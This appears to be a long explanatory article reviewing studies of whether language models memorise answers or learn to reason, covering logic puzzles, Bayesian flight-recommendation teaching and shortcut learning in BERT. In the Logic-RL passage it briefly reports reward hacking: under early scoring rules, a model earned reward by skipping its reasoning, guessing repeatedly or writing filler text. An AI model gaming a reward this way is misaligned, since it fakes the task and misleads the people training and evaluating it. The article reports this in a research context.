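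Finally, the researchers examined the internal activity of Llama3-8B models fine-tuned only on answers. They gave the models a puzzle followed by a statement about one person's role, such as "Oliver is a knight". They recorded each layer's activity for 200 true statements and 200 false ones, then fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Probe accuracy peaked at nearly 100% around the 14th or 15th layer, whereas before fine-tuning it was usually below 90%. For puzzles with more people, the probe passed 85% only at later layers, as one would expect if the network were working through the claims.

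However, these figures measure the probe's accuracy on the 400 statements used to fit it. Each layer of Llama3-8B gives 4,096 numbers per statement. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can often separate even arbitrary groups, so near-perfect accuracy means little by itself. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is more informative, because the same procedure separated the statements less well in that model.

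### Why both measures can be high

LiMem and fresh-sample accuracy can both be high because a model can store answers and also learn to solve puzzles. Suppose a model has stored the answers to all its training puzzles and has a skill that solves half of all puzzles, old or new. It gets 100% on the training puzzles, 50% on fresh ones and 50% on altered training puzzles, so its LiMem is 0.5. If the skill improved until it solved 80% of puzzles, LiMem would fall to 0.2 even though the model still had every stored answer. Once a model solves all its training puzzles, LiMem equals its error rate on the altered ones, so it falls as the skill improves.

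Earlier in training, LiMem can rise while the skill is improving. A model might first solve 30% of its training puzzles with a consistency ratio of 20%, and later solve 95% with a ratio of 50%. Its LiMem would roughly double, from 0.24 to 0.475, but the share of puzzles it solved in both forms would rise from 6% to 47.5%. Xie and colleagues observed LiMem and the consistency ratio rising together during training, and conclude that models learn to reason as they memorise more. Both measures also rise simply because training continues, so the result does not show that memorising answers helps a model to reason.

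The researchers then tried to predict which training puzzles a model would solve only in their original form. They trained a classifier on the text of three-person puzzles, the worked steps and the model's responses. Given a random pair of puzzles, one solved only in its original form and one solved consistently, the classifier correctly distinguished them 63% of the time for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers and 79% of the time for GPT-4o-mini trained on worked steps. Guessing would give 50%. For Llama3-8B, the network's internal activity gave better predictions than the text, at 70% against 63%. The two groups therefore differ in detectable ways, but no clear rule separates them.

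### Does a failed perturbation always mean memorisation?

A model that solves puzzles unreliably will sometimes get one right and an altered version wrong, even if it has not memorised the original. Xie and colleagues' own control shows this. They altered fresh test puzzles that the models had solved, and the models failed on some of the altered versions. The models had never trained on the originals, so they had no stored answers to recall.

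If a model has no stored answers and solves each puzzle, original or altered, independently with probability a, its expected LiMem is a(1 − a), which is at most 25%, when a is one half. The score on eight-person training puzzles was about 50%, so unreliability alone cannot account for it unless the altered puzzles were also harder than the originals. The researchers designed the alterations to keep the difficulty roughly the same.

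Comparing training puzzles with fresh ones gives better evidence. On puzzles with five or eight people, the consistency ratio was generally lower for training puzzles than for fresh ones, while on puzzles with three people the ratios were similar. A model that had memorised some answers and partly learned the skill would have a lower ratio on training puzzles. The fresh puzzles it solves are mostly within its skill, so it can often solve their altered versions too. The training puzzles it solves include some that it can only recall, so it fails more often on their altered versions.

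The wrong answers could provide further evidence of recall, because a recalled answer would match the solution to the original puzzle. LiMem does not use this information, since it counts every failure alike. An eight-person puzzle has 255 possible wrong answers, so a model choosing among them at random would rarely give the old solution. A careless solver would give it more often, because it still fits every claim except the one that changed. Counting old solutions given to altered fresh puzzles would show how often carelessness produces them, and a higher rate on altered training puzzles would point to recall.

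*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports such traces in models' answers to altered versions of well-known puzzles. Most responses contained assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Even models that reason at length before answering gave the original solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the altered puzzle had a different setting, which suggests that the familiar wording had contributed to their errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar behaviour across 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions, with models confidently repeating solutions that no longer applied.

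*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests recall by pairing real riddles with questions that look like riddles but contain no trick. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely to answer the matching question correctly (odds ratio 0.76). A difference in general ability would have moved both likelihoods in the same direction. The models answered about half of the questions without a trick as if they had one. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this mistake, while each of the other models made it more than a third of the time.

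Other failures have little to do with stored answers. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles about what people know. In the best-known example, children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own, and must work out from one another's answers whether they are muddy. Most of the models still solved such puzzles when the story was about gymnasts or safety inspections instead. But accuracy fell sharply for every model when each person could see only a random selection of the others.

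Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match a puzzle to a familiar type and apply the solution for that type. On this view, recalling an exact answer is the extreme case of such matching. But the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles with partial views are also harder, so the fall in accuracy does not prove that the models were relying on familiar patterns. It does show that a model can solve puzzles despite large changes in wording and still fail when the inference changes.

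### Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people each. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer. A program gave it 2 points if every role was right, took away 1.5 if any was wrong, and took away 2 if the answer was missing or unreadable. The program also added or took away one point for the format of the response.

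The format rule had to be strict because early versions rewarded the model even when it skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly or filled the space for reasoning with phrases such as "thinking process here". After the researchers tightened the rule, the average response grew from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 2,000 over the first 1,000 training steps.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles the model solved before and after training, with the scores of two larger reasoning models for comparison.

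| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 73 | 77 | 78 | 75 | 88 | 83 |
| o3-mini-high | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 83 |

The trained model solved 67% of eight-person puzzles without training on any. GPT-4o-mini scored 52% after training on 10,000 of them, but it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the two results do not show which kind of training works better.

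Xie, Gao and colleagues used LiMem to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) more directly, and summarise the result as "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes". For SFT, they sampled many answers from the original Qwen model and trained on the shortest correct one for each puzzle. Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose only slightly, while LiMem on the training puzzles rose quickly. With RL, accuracy rose much more, and LiMem barely increased or even fell.

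However, the supervised model learned from poor examples. They came from a model that could solve few of the larger puzzles, and the shortest correct answers may well have included lucky guesses. Supervised training did much better in *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), where a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Its accuracy on 500 held-out puzzles with three to seven people rose from 19.4% to 81%. The quality of the training examples may explain much of the difference that *Logic-RL* attributes to the training method.

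### Storage that does not change test accuracy

Memorisation can also increase while test accuracy stays almost the same. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the model scored 75.6% after three passes through the training data and 76.4% after ten. But its perplexity on the test solutions was 4.52 times as high after ten passes as after three.

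Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. It is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · log p),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole reference solution and n is the number of tokens in it. Most problems have several valid solutions, and the reference shows only one. A model can therefore find the reference very unlikely and still reach the correct answer another way. Ruan and colleagues argue that long training makes the model too confident in the solution paths it has memorised, so that it assigns little probability to valid alternatives.

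The extra training had drawbacks. When the researchers added a harmless opening phrase such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", the average score fell to 72.4% for the later version and 74.1% for the earlier one. The later version also gained less from repeated attempts at the same problem, because its answers were less varied.

Across six other benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. About half of this drop came from one set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so both versions probably had trouble with the answer format. The later version did better on another of the six benchmarks. The evidence for a loss of general ability is therefore weaker than the evidence for the change in perplexity.

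Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, increased memorisation deliberately. They trained models with a mixture of two losses, or measures of error:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss.

The sharpened loss multiplies the differences between the model's scores for possible next words by ten before turning them into probabilities. This pushes the model to score the correct word clearly above the others. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore increases the pressure to memorise without changing the data, the architecture or the number of training steps. For each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers repeated 50 questions and their answers many times in the training data and held out 950 others.

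Accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose with α for all six models on all five benchmarks, by as much as 38 percentage points over the full range. Accuracy on the held-out questions never changed by more than 0.7 points. This is evidence that a model can store more answers without getting better or worse at new questions. It is more direct than the evidence from the puzzle study, where everything changed together during training.

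The result is limited because the models were weak by current standards, training lasted only 449 steps, and the benchmarks were fixed collections with no generator to produce new questions. Some reported figures also disagree. GPT-2 Small with ordinary training scores 45.8% on held-out science questions in one table and 63.2% in another. The direction of the results is consistent, and therefore more reliable than their exact size. Some ways of adding pressure can also do harm. When Zhang and Emami used only a sharpened loss, without any ordinary loss, the strongest sharpening gave a held-out score about two points lower than the mildest.

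### How well current models solve the puzzles

Language models have quickly become better at Knights and Knaves puzzles without being fine-tuned on them. In the original 2024 study, the best models other than OpenAI's o1 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. By early 2025, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1 were solving 83% of eight-person puzzles.

The results for o1 conflict. Xie and colleagues report 86% on eight-person puzzles and 67% on 18-person puzzles, whereas Xie, Gao and colleagues report only 20% on eight-person puzzles for the December 2024 version. A difference that large probably comes from the test settings or how each group extracted the answers, and is a reason to be cautious about comparing scores between studies. All these models are now out of date. The best models of late 2026 are much better at reasoning in general and very probably solve eight-person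 puzzles more reliably.

Researchers still use the puzzles to study training methods. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses puzzles with two to eight people because a solver can check each claim as a logical constraint. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the three- to seven-person training sets, partly on the grounds that the task is unlikely to be in a model's pretraining data. That assumption was safer in 2024, because Xie and colleagues published their training and test puzzles and newer models may have been trained on them. Testers can avoid this problem by generating puzzles from new seeds, and can include more than eight people if the usual sizes have become too easy.

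## Comparing a fine-tuned model with a known optimal reasoner

Each logic puzzle in the previous section has a single answer that follows from its text, but in many other tasks the evidence only makes some answers more likely than others. Even a perfect reasoner gets some fresh samples wrong in these tasks, so a low score may reflect either poor reasoning or weak evidence. If the generative process is fully known, testers can distinguish the two by using a program to compute the most likely answer to each sample given the evidence. They can then measure how often a model gives that answer, as well as how often the model is right.

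In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues built a test of this kind around flight recommendations. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

### The flight-recommendation task

An assistant helps one simulated user choose flights over five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, with their departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user prefers. The user's preferences are fixed but hidden, so the assistant has to infer them from the user's choices.

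A preference is a set of four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means that the user wants a low value, such as a low price. Feature values range from 0 to 1. A flight's reward is the weighted sum of its features, and the user always chooses the flight with the highest reward. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, which leaves 624 possible preferences after excluding the user who is indifferent to everything.

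The optimal reasoner for this task is a program, the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving all 624 preferences the same probability. After each choice c, it updates the probability of every preference θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) · P(θ′),

where P(θ) is the probability before the choice and the sum runs over all preferences θ′. The term P(c | θ) is 1 if a user with preference θ would choose c, and 0 otherwise. Each choice therefore eliminates the preferences that conflict with it and scales up the rest. To make a recommendation, the program averages the weights of the remaining preferences, in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the flight with the highest reward under the average weights.

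Suppose only two preferences were possible, each with probability 0.5. One kind of user cares only about a short flight (a weight of −1 on duration) and the other only about a low price (a weight of −1 on price). The three flights differ only in duration and price.

| | Duration | Price | Reward if the user wants a short flight | Reward if the user wants a cheap flight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
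| Flight 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Flight 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Flight 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 3, and the user chooses Flight 1. A user who wants a short flight would certainly make that choice and a user who wants a cheap one never would, so

P(short | Flight 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

From then on, the program recommends the shortest flight. If both kinds of user would have chosen the same flight, both probabilities would have stayed at 0.5.

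The example also shows why the optimal reasoner sometimes misses the user's true choice. Before the first choice, nothing distinguishes the two users, so no assistant could expect to be right more than half the time. The Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 3, which neither user would choose, so it is certain to be wrong. Its rule maximises the user's expected reward, and a compromise can have the highest expected reward without being either user's favourite. Qiu and colleagues describe its performance as the best that any system could achieve, which is true of expected reward but not quite of accuracy.

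With all 624 preferences included, the Bayesian Assistant picks the user's favourite from new sets of flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. A model that scores 76% after five rounds is therefore close to the reference, much as a model that scores 88% is close to the maximum when random label errors cap accuracy at 90%.

### Training on best guesses or on true choices

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, each scored 37% or 38% after five rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 51%, and human volunteers in the assistant's role scored 47% with a subset of the users. Current models may well do better without fine-tuning.

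The researchers generated ten interactions for each of the 624 preferences and used them for supervised fine-tuning in two ways. In *oracle teaching*, the model learned to reproduce the user's true choice in every round. In *Bayesian teaching*, it learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, even when it was wrong. The models trained only on flights. The table shows their percentage accuracy after five rounds, both before fine-tuning and after each kind of teaching.

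| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

The teacher's guesses work better as training data than the correct answers, and the two-preference example suggests why. In its first round, oracle teaching would train the model to answer "Flight 1" for one user and "Flight 2" for the other, although the model's input would be identical in both cases. Bayesian teaching would train it to answer "Flight 3" both times. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations are easier to learn from because they depend only on evidence that is also in the model's input.

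Oracle teaching, which trains a model to predict true outcomes, should still work in principle. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out the standard result that, with unlimited data and capacity, a model trained this way will arrive at the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Bayesian teaching would then be better only because it is more efficient, and its advantage should shrink with more data. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more examples.

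They also used Gemma to test two other explanations. Making 40% of the answers in oracle teaching wrong at random lowered accuracy from 61% to 45%, which suggests that the Bayesian Assistant's mistakes don't help simply by preventing the model from fitting its training data too closely. Bayesian teaching still did better than oracle teaching when the teacher's initial probabilities no longer matched the simulated users exactly. Teachers that started from two distorted sets of probabilities produced models with 71% and 66% accuracy.

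### New users and new domains

The test interactions were new, and recalling whole training examples could hardly have helped, because there are 3 × 11³ = 3,993 possible flights and more than 60 billion ordered sets of three. But the simulated users were new only in a limited sense, since fine-tuning had covered all 624 preferences. A model that had learned these as a fixed list would do just as well on this test as one that could infer any preference.

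Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, show how a tester could separate these possibilities by using two optimal reasoners. They trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks, one of which was to predict draws of balls from urns with different mixtures. A memorising reasoner assumes that every new sequence comes from one of the training urns. A generalising reasoner allows for any urn that the generative process could produce. If d measures the distance between two sets of predictions, the model's position between the reasoners is

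½ · [1 + (d(model, generalising) − d(model, memorising)) / d(generalising, memorising)],

which is 0 for a perfect match with the generalising reasoner and 1 for a perfect match with the memorising one. Models trained on few urns behaved like the memorising reasoner, and models trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, the models started closer to the generalising reasoner and moved towards the memorising one as training went on.

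In the flight task, the two reasoners are identical because the training preferences include all 624 possible preferences. Holding some of these out of fine-tuning and testing on them would have made the reasoners differ.

Some of the other tests by Qiu and colleagues go beyond the training preferences. They varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding some that were absent from fine-tuning, such as the number of bags. Both kinds of teaching still gave large gains, and Bayesian teaching gave larger ones. The features in the hotel task were distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities. The web-shopping task used descriptions of real products, for which it is hard to write down the space of preferences or build a Bayesian Assistant, so the researchers compared the flight-trained models with models fine-tuned on shopping itself, which scored 81% to 84%.

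These results show transfer to new features and new subject matter, but in every task the model sees some options, learns which one the user chose, and predicts the next choice. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, found no transfer between tasks that differ more. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that asks its own questions in three games: working out hidden logic circuits, recommending films and guessing words. Models trained on any two games could play both, but did not beat the original model on the third by more than chance variation.

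Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. Only about 60% of their choices matched those preferences, so every assistant was less accurate than with simulated users. The original models did well from the start without improving over the rounds, probably because most people want cheap flights. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) mentions the assumption that users want cheap flights as a simple rule that models fall back on without special training.

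The models trained with Bayesian teaching did better with these human users than the Bayesian Assistant, which is optimal only for the process it assumes. Under the Assistant's rule, a single careless choice can permanently eliminate the user's real preference, because P(c | θ) becomes 0. Its equal starting probabilities also don't reflect how popular cheap flights are. A fair reference for human users would have to allow for occasional mistakes.

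### Agreement on held-out interactions

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the models from the flight study more closely, mainly the Gemma versions. It measured how often each model's fifth-round recommendation agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's. On 624 held-out interactions, agreement was 84% after Bayesian teaching, 69% after oracle teaching, and near the chance level of one third for the original model. With this many interactions, the margins of error are only three to four percentage points, so the difference between the two teaching methods is well established.

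Measuring agreement with the optimal reasoner favours Bayesian teaching to some extent, because this method trains the model on the answers that the test counts as correct, including compromise flights that no user wants. But models trained this way also matched users' true choices more often, so the choice of measure does not fully explain their advantage.

Three altered test sets check particular properties of Bayes' rule. The first reorders the earlier rounds. This should make no difference, because the probability of a preference after several choices is proportional to

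P(θ) · P(c₁ | θ) · P(c₂ | θ) · …,

and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. In the low-noise set, one of the user's choices is random, and in the high-noise set three are. The table gives percentages. The agreement figures in its last three rows follow from the coefficients of a regression that Tsvilodub and colleagues report.

| Test set | Bayesian Assistant matches the user's true choice | Agreement with the Assistant after Bayesian teaching | Agreement with the Assistant after oracle teaching |
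|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 84 | 69 |
| Reordered | 81 | 84 | 68 |
| Low noise | 68 | 86 | 64 |
| High noise | 42 | 77 | 59 |

Only the falls in agreement on the high-noise set are statistically significant. On that set, a model that followed the Bayesian Assistant perfectly would match the user only 42% of the time, because of misleading evidence rather than poor reasoning.

The two fine-tuned models differ in the kind of errors they make as well as the number. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at the probabilities each model gave to the three flights when its choice differed from the Bayesian Assistant's. After Bayesian teaching, the model gave an average of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. After oracle teaching, the averages were 48% and 26%, so more probability went to a clearly bad option. Both models disagreed with the Assistant more often when it rated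 the flights similarly, and this pattern was stronger after Bayesian teaching.

A model's output probabilities contain more information than its final choice alone. Agarwal and colleagues compared the whole distribution with the one given by Bayes' rule. They trained small transformers from scratch to predict a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After the model has seen k − 1 pairs, Bayes' rule gives each of the remaining 21 − k outputs an equal probability. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings and the model trained on only 100,000, so it could not have stored the answers. On 2,000 held-out sequences, the total difference between its probabilities for new inputs and the exact ones averaged about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.

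The flight task doesn't allow such an exact comparison, because the Bayesian Assistant produces a choice rather than probabilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to convert its expected rewards into probabilities using a formula with adjustable sharpness. At the default setting, the models looked far too confident, giving their preferred flight an average probability of about 73% where the Assistant gave 46%. A sharper setting fitted the models better, so their apparent overconfidence depends partly on the formula.

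### From beliefs to recommendations

Even perfect agreement with the optimal reasoner on fresh samples would not show how a model makes its choices. Different beliefs about a user (probability distributions over the user's preferences) can favour the same flight. A model might also do well by recommending whatever most resembles the user's earlier choices, without representing preferences at all.

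Li and colleagues give an example of a model that imitated its teacher without learning the full inference. When trained only on the teacher's questions and final recommendations, the model picked the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time. An optimal decision rule applied to the answers it had collected recovered much of the teacher's success, so its questions were fairly good. Training the model to write out the teacher's beliefs as well raised its success to 34.5%, compared with 41% for the teacher.

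Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to look for beliefs inside the flight models, as in the puzzle study. The probes could recover much of the Bayesian Assistant's belief about the user from about the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers onward. The KL divergence between the probes' estimate and the Assistant's belief, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, fell to 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. In the original model, the probes did little better than assuming that every preference was equally likely.

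A network can contain information that it does not use, so the researchers also changed the model's beliefs directly. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 interactions that strongly suggested one preference, such as a liking for long flights. They blended this average into the model's activity during other interactions, across eight layers and 33 tokens. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. Averaged over both kinds of case, a model unaffected by the intervention would score 50%. Gemma scored 77% after Bayesian teaching and 52% after oracle teaching. Blending in random activity had almost no effect.

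This is good evidence that the first model uses its beliefs, but weaker evidence that the second does not, because the researchers chose the layers and strength of the intervention to suit the first. The effect was smaller in Llama and near chance in Qwen, even after Bayesian teaching.

Another experiment tested how well the models use their beliefs, separately from the quality of those beliefs. The researchers applied the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation rule to the beliefs that the probes had read from each Gemma model. After Bayesian teaching, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of what the probes could find. After oracle teaching, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that the model held useful information that it did not use in its recommendations. Llama showed the same pattern. In Qwen, however, the gain was 7 points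 after Bayesian teaching and 6 after oracle teaching, so the paper's conclusion that Bayesian teaching makes models as Bayesian as their beliefs allow does not hold equally for all three models.

Bayes' rule also allows more than one method of calculation. A reasoner can update a running belief after each round, or keep all the choices and combine them at the end, and the answer is the same. To find out which method is closer to Gemma's, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections that carry information between parts of the text. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the remaining connections suited a calculation at the end, and to 56% when they suited a running belief. Gemma therefore seems closer to combining the evidence at the end, but agreement fell substantially in both cases, so neither method fully describes its computation.

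## High scores on fresh samples without the reasoning procedure

In the flight study, the same program generated the training data and the held-out interactions, with the same settings. A model can do very well on such a test by exploiting regularities in how the sampler picks problems, even when the problem space is far too large to memorise. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is outdated, but the experiment remains the clearest objection to the fresh-sample test, because the researchers controlled the whole problem space and knew that the model could represent the right procedure.

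### A closed space of deduction problems

The problem space, SimpleLogic, consists of yes-or-no questions about a person named Alice. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is kind"), some rules ("If kind and calm, then brave") and a query ("Alice is brave?"). The answer is yes if the query follows from the facts and rules. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. There are at most four rules per adjective, and each rule has one to three conditions. The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds of deduction it needs, from 0 for a stated fact up to 6. For an unprovable query, depth is how far a search backwards from the query must go before it fails.

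Forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions it has already proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can do this by setting its weights by hand. The first layer puts the text into a standard form, and each later layer performs one round. For each condition of a rule, the layer looks up whether the adjective is proved, and gets a value of at least 0.8 if it is and at most 0.2 if it is not. It then adds the three values to get s, counting unused conditions as proved, and computes

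10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1; otherwise, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth 10, so the network is large enough for the task. The proof does not show that training would find these weights.

### Drawing one problem in two ways

Drawing uniformly from SimpleLogic would make a poor test, because more than 99.99% of its problems have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that spread their problems over all sizes. Either could produce this one:

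- Fact: Alice is kind.
- Rules: If kind, then brave. If brave, then proud. If shy, then tired. If tired, then rude. If kind and shy, then rude.
- Query: Alice is proud?

The *rules-first* sampler picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, here six, one and five. It fills the rules with random adjectives, picks "kind" as the fact and "proud" as the query, and only then works out the answer by forward chaining. "Kind" gives "brave" and "brave" gives "proud", so the answer is yes.

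The *labels-first* sampler arranges the six adjectives in layers, here three layers of two, and labels each adjective true or false at random. Suppose "kind", "brave" and "proud" are true, while "shy", "tired" and "rude" are false. For every adjective above the first layer, the sampler writes a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label, which gives the first four rules. It then adds random rules, except any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. "If kind and shy, then rude" is allowed because "shy" is false, but "If kind, then rude" is not. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts, and the query's answer is already known from the labels.

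According to the published pseudocode, and assuming layers of equal size, this problem is roughly a thousand times as likely under the labels-first sampler as under the rules-first sampler, because the labels-first sampler routinely builds parallel chains of this kind and the rules-first sampler produces them only by chance.

The rules-first sampler can produce every problem in the space, but the labels-first pseudocode cannot, although Zhang and colleagues state that both samplers can. With five adjectives, the pseudocode makes at most two layers, so everything provable follows from the facts in one step, and problems with two-step proofs never appear. This omission does not affect the most important comparison, in which a model is trained on rules-first problems and tested on labels-first ones.

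### What BERT learned

The researchers drew 560,000 problems from each sampler, 80,000 for each depth, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT on each sampler's problems and another on a mixture. They also wrote a third sampler by slightly altering the labels-first one, so that a conclusion tends to have more alternative proofs. The table shows percentage accuracy by depth.

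| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
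| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, where random guessing would score 50%, the model trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5% on fresh rules-first samples and 57.3% on labels-first ones. The model trained on labels-first problems transferred worst at depth 2, scoring 99.9% on labels-first problems and 53.0% on rules-first ones. Training on both kinds gave only 55.2% at depth 6 on problems from the third sampler, although it had seemed to fix the poor transfer between the first two.

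Recalling memorised examples cannot explain the high scores, because there are more than 10³¹ ways to choose 30 adjectives from 150, even before rules are added. The models had learned something general about each sampler's problems, but it was not forward chaining, at least for the deeper problems.

### How shortcuts arise

One shortcut is to count the rules. Adding a rule to a problem can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer yes. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was yes for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A program that only counted the rules and answered yes above 40 would do better than chance.

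The number of facts has a similar effect. The average length of the statements has the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. These patterns are likely in any sampler that nobody has deliberately balanced, and they are not faults in the generator, unlike the random futoshiki signs described earlier. Their strength, and even their direction, depends on the sampler.

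Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with small networks of a more recent design and measured how strongly such features correlate with the answer "yes", on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feature of the problem | Rules-first | Labels-first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
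| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Times the query's adjective appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |

A high ratio of rules to facts predicts a "yes" answer in problems from the labels-first sampler, but weakly predicts "no" in problems from the rules-first sampler. A model that had learned to rely on this ratio from labels-first problems would be misled by it on rules-first problems.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains, for a different task, why training would settle for such features when the network can represent the real procedure. The input is a graph of 20 points, some joined by lines, and the model must decide for every pair of points whether a path connects them. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on random graphs in which each possible line was present with probability 0.08. The models were almost perfect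 on fresh random graphs but scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, which the random sampler can produce but almost never does. One wrong pair made a whole graph count as wrong, but this rule applied to the random graphs too.

Ye and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about its weights, a simplified transformer with L layers can reliably follow paths of up to 3ᴸ lines. With two layers the limit is nine, just enough for a chain of ten points. Many random training graphs contain longer paths, which the network cannot trace. Training on them therefore rewards other methods that often give the right answer, such as predicting a connection whenever both points have many lines. When the researchers removed the graphs with paths too long for the network, the same two-layer design learned to handle the chains. Simplified models trained only on graphs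 with very short paths failed on longer ones.

This explanation does not directly apply to SimpleLogic, where no problem went deeper than 6 and BERT had the capacity for 10 rounds. Capacity limits what training can find, but training may find the shortcut first even when the network has ample capacity for the reasoning procedure.

### Why balancing one feature is not enough

The obvious repair is to remove the clue from the training data. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the number of rules, by discarding problems until yes and no were equally common at each rule count. They also wanted to keep the original mix of sizes, which makes balancing expensive. If a share p of the problems with a given feature have the answer yes, and p is above one half, the generator must write k times as many problems to supply enough with the answer no, where

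k · (1 − p) = 1/2, so k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

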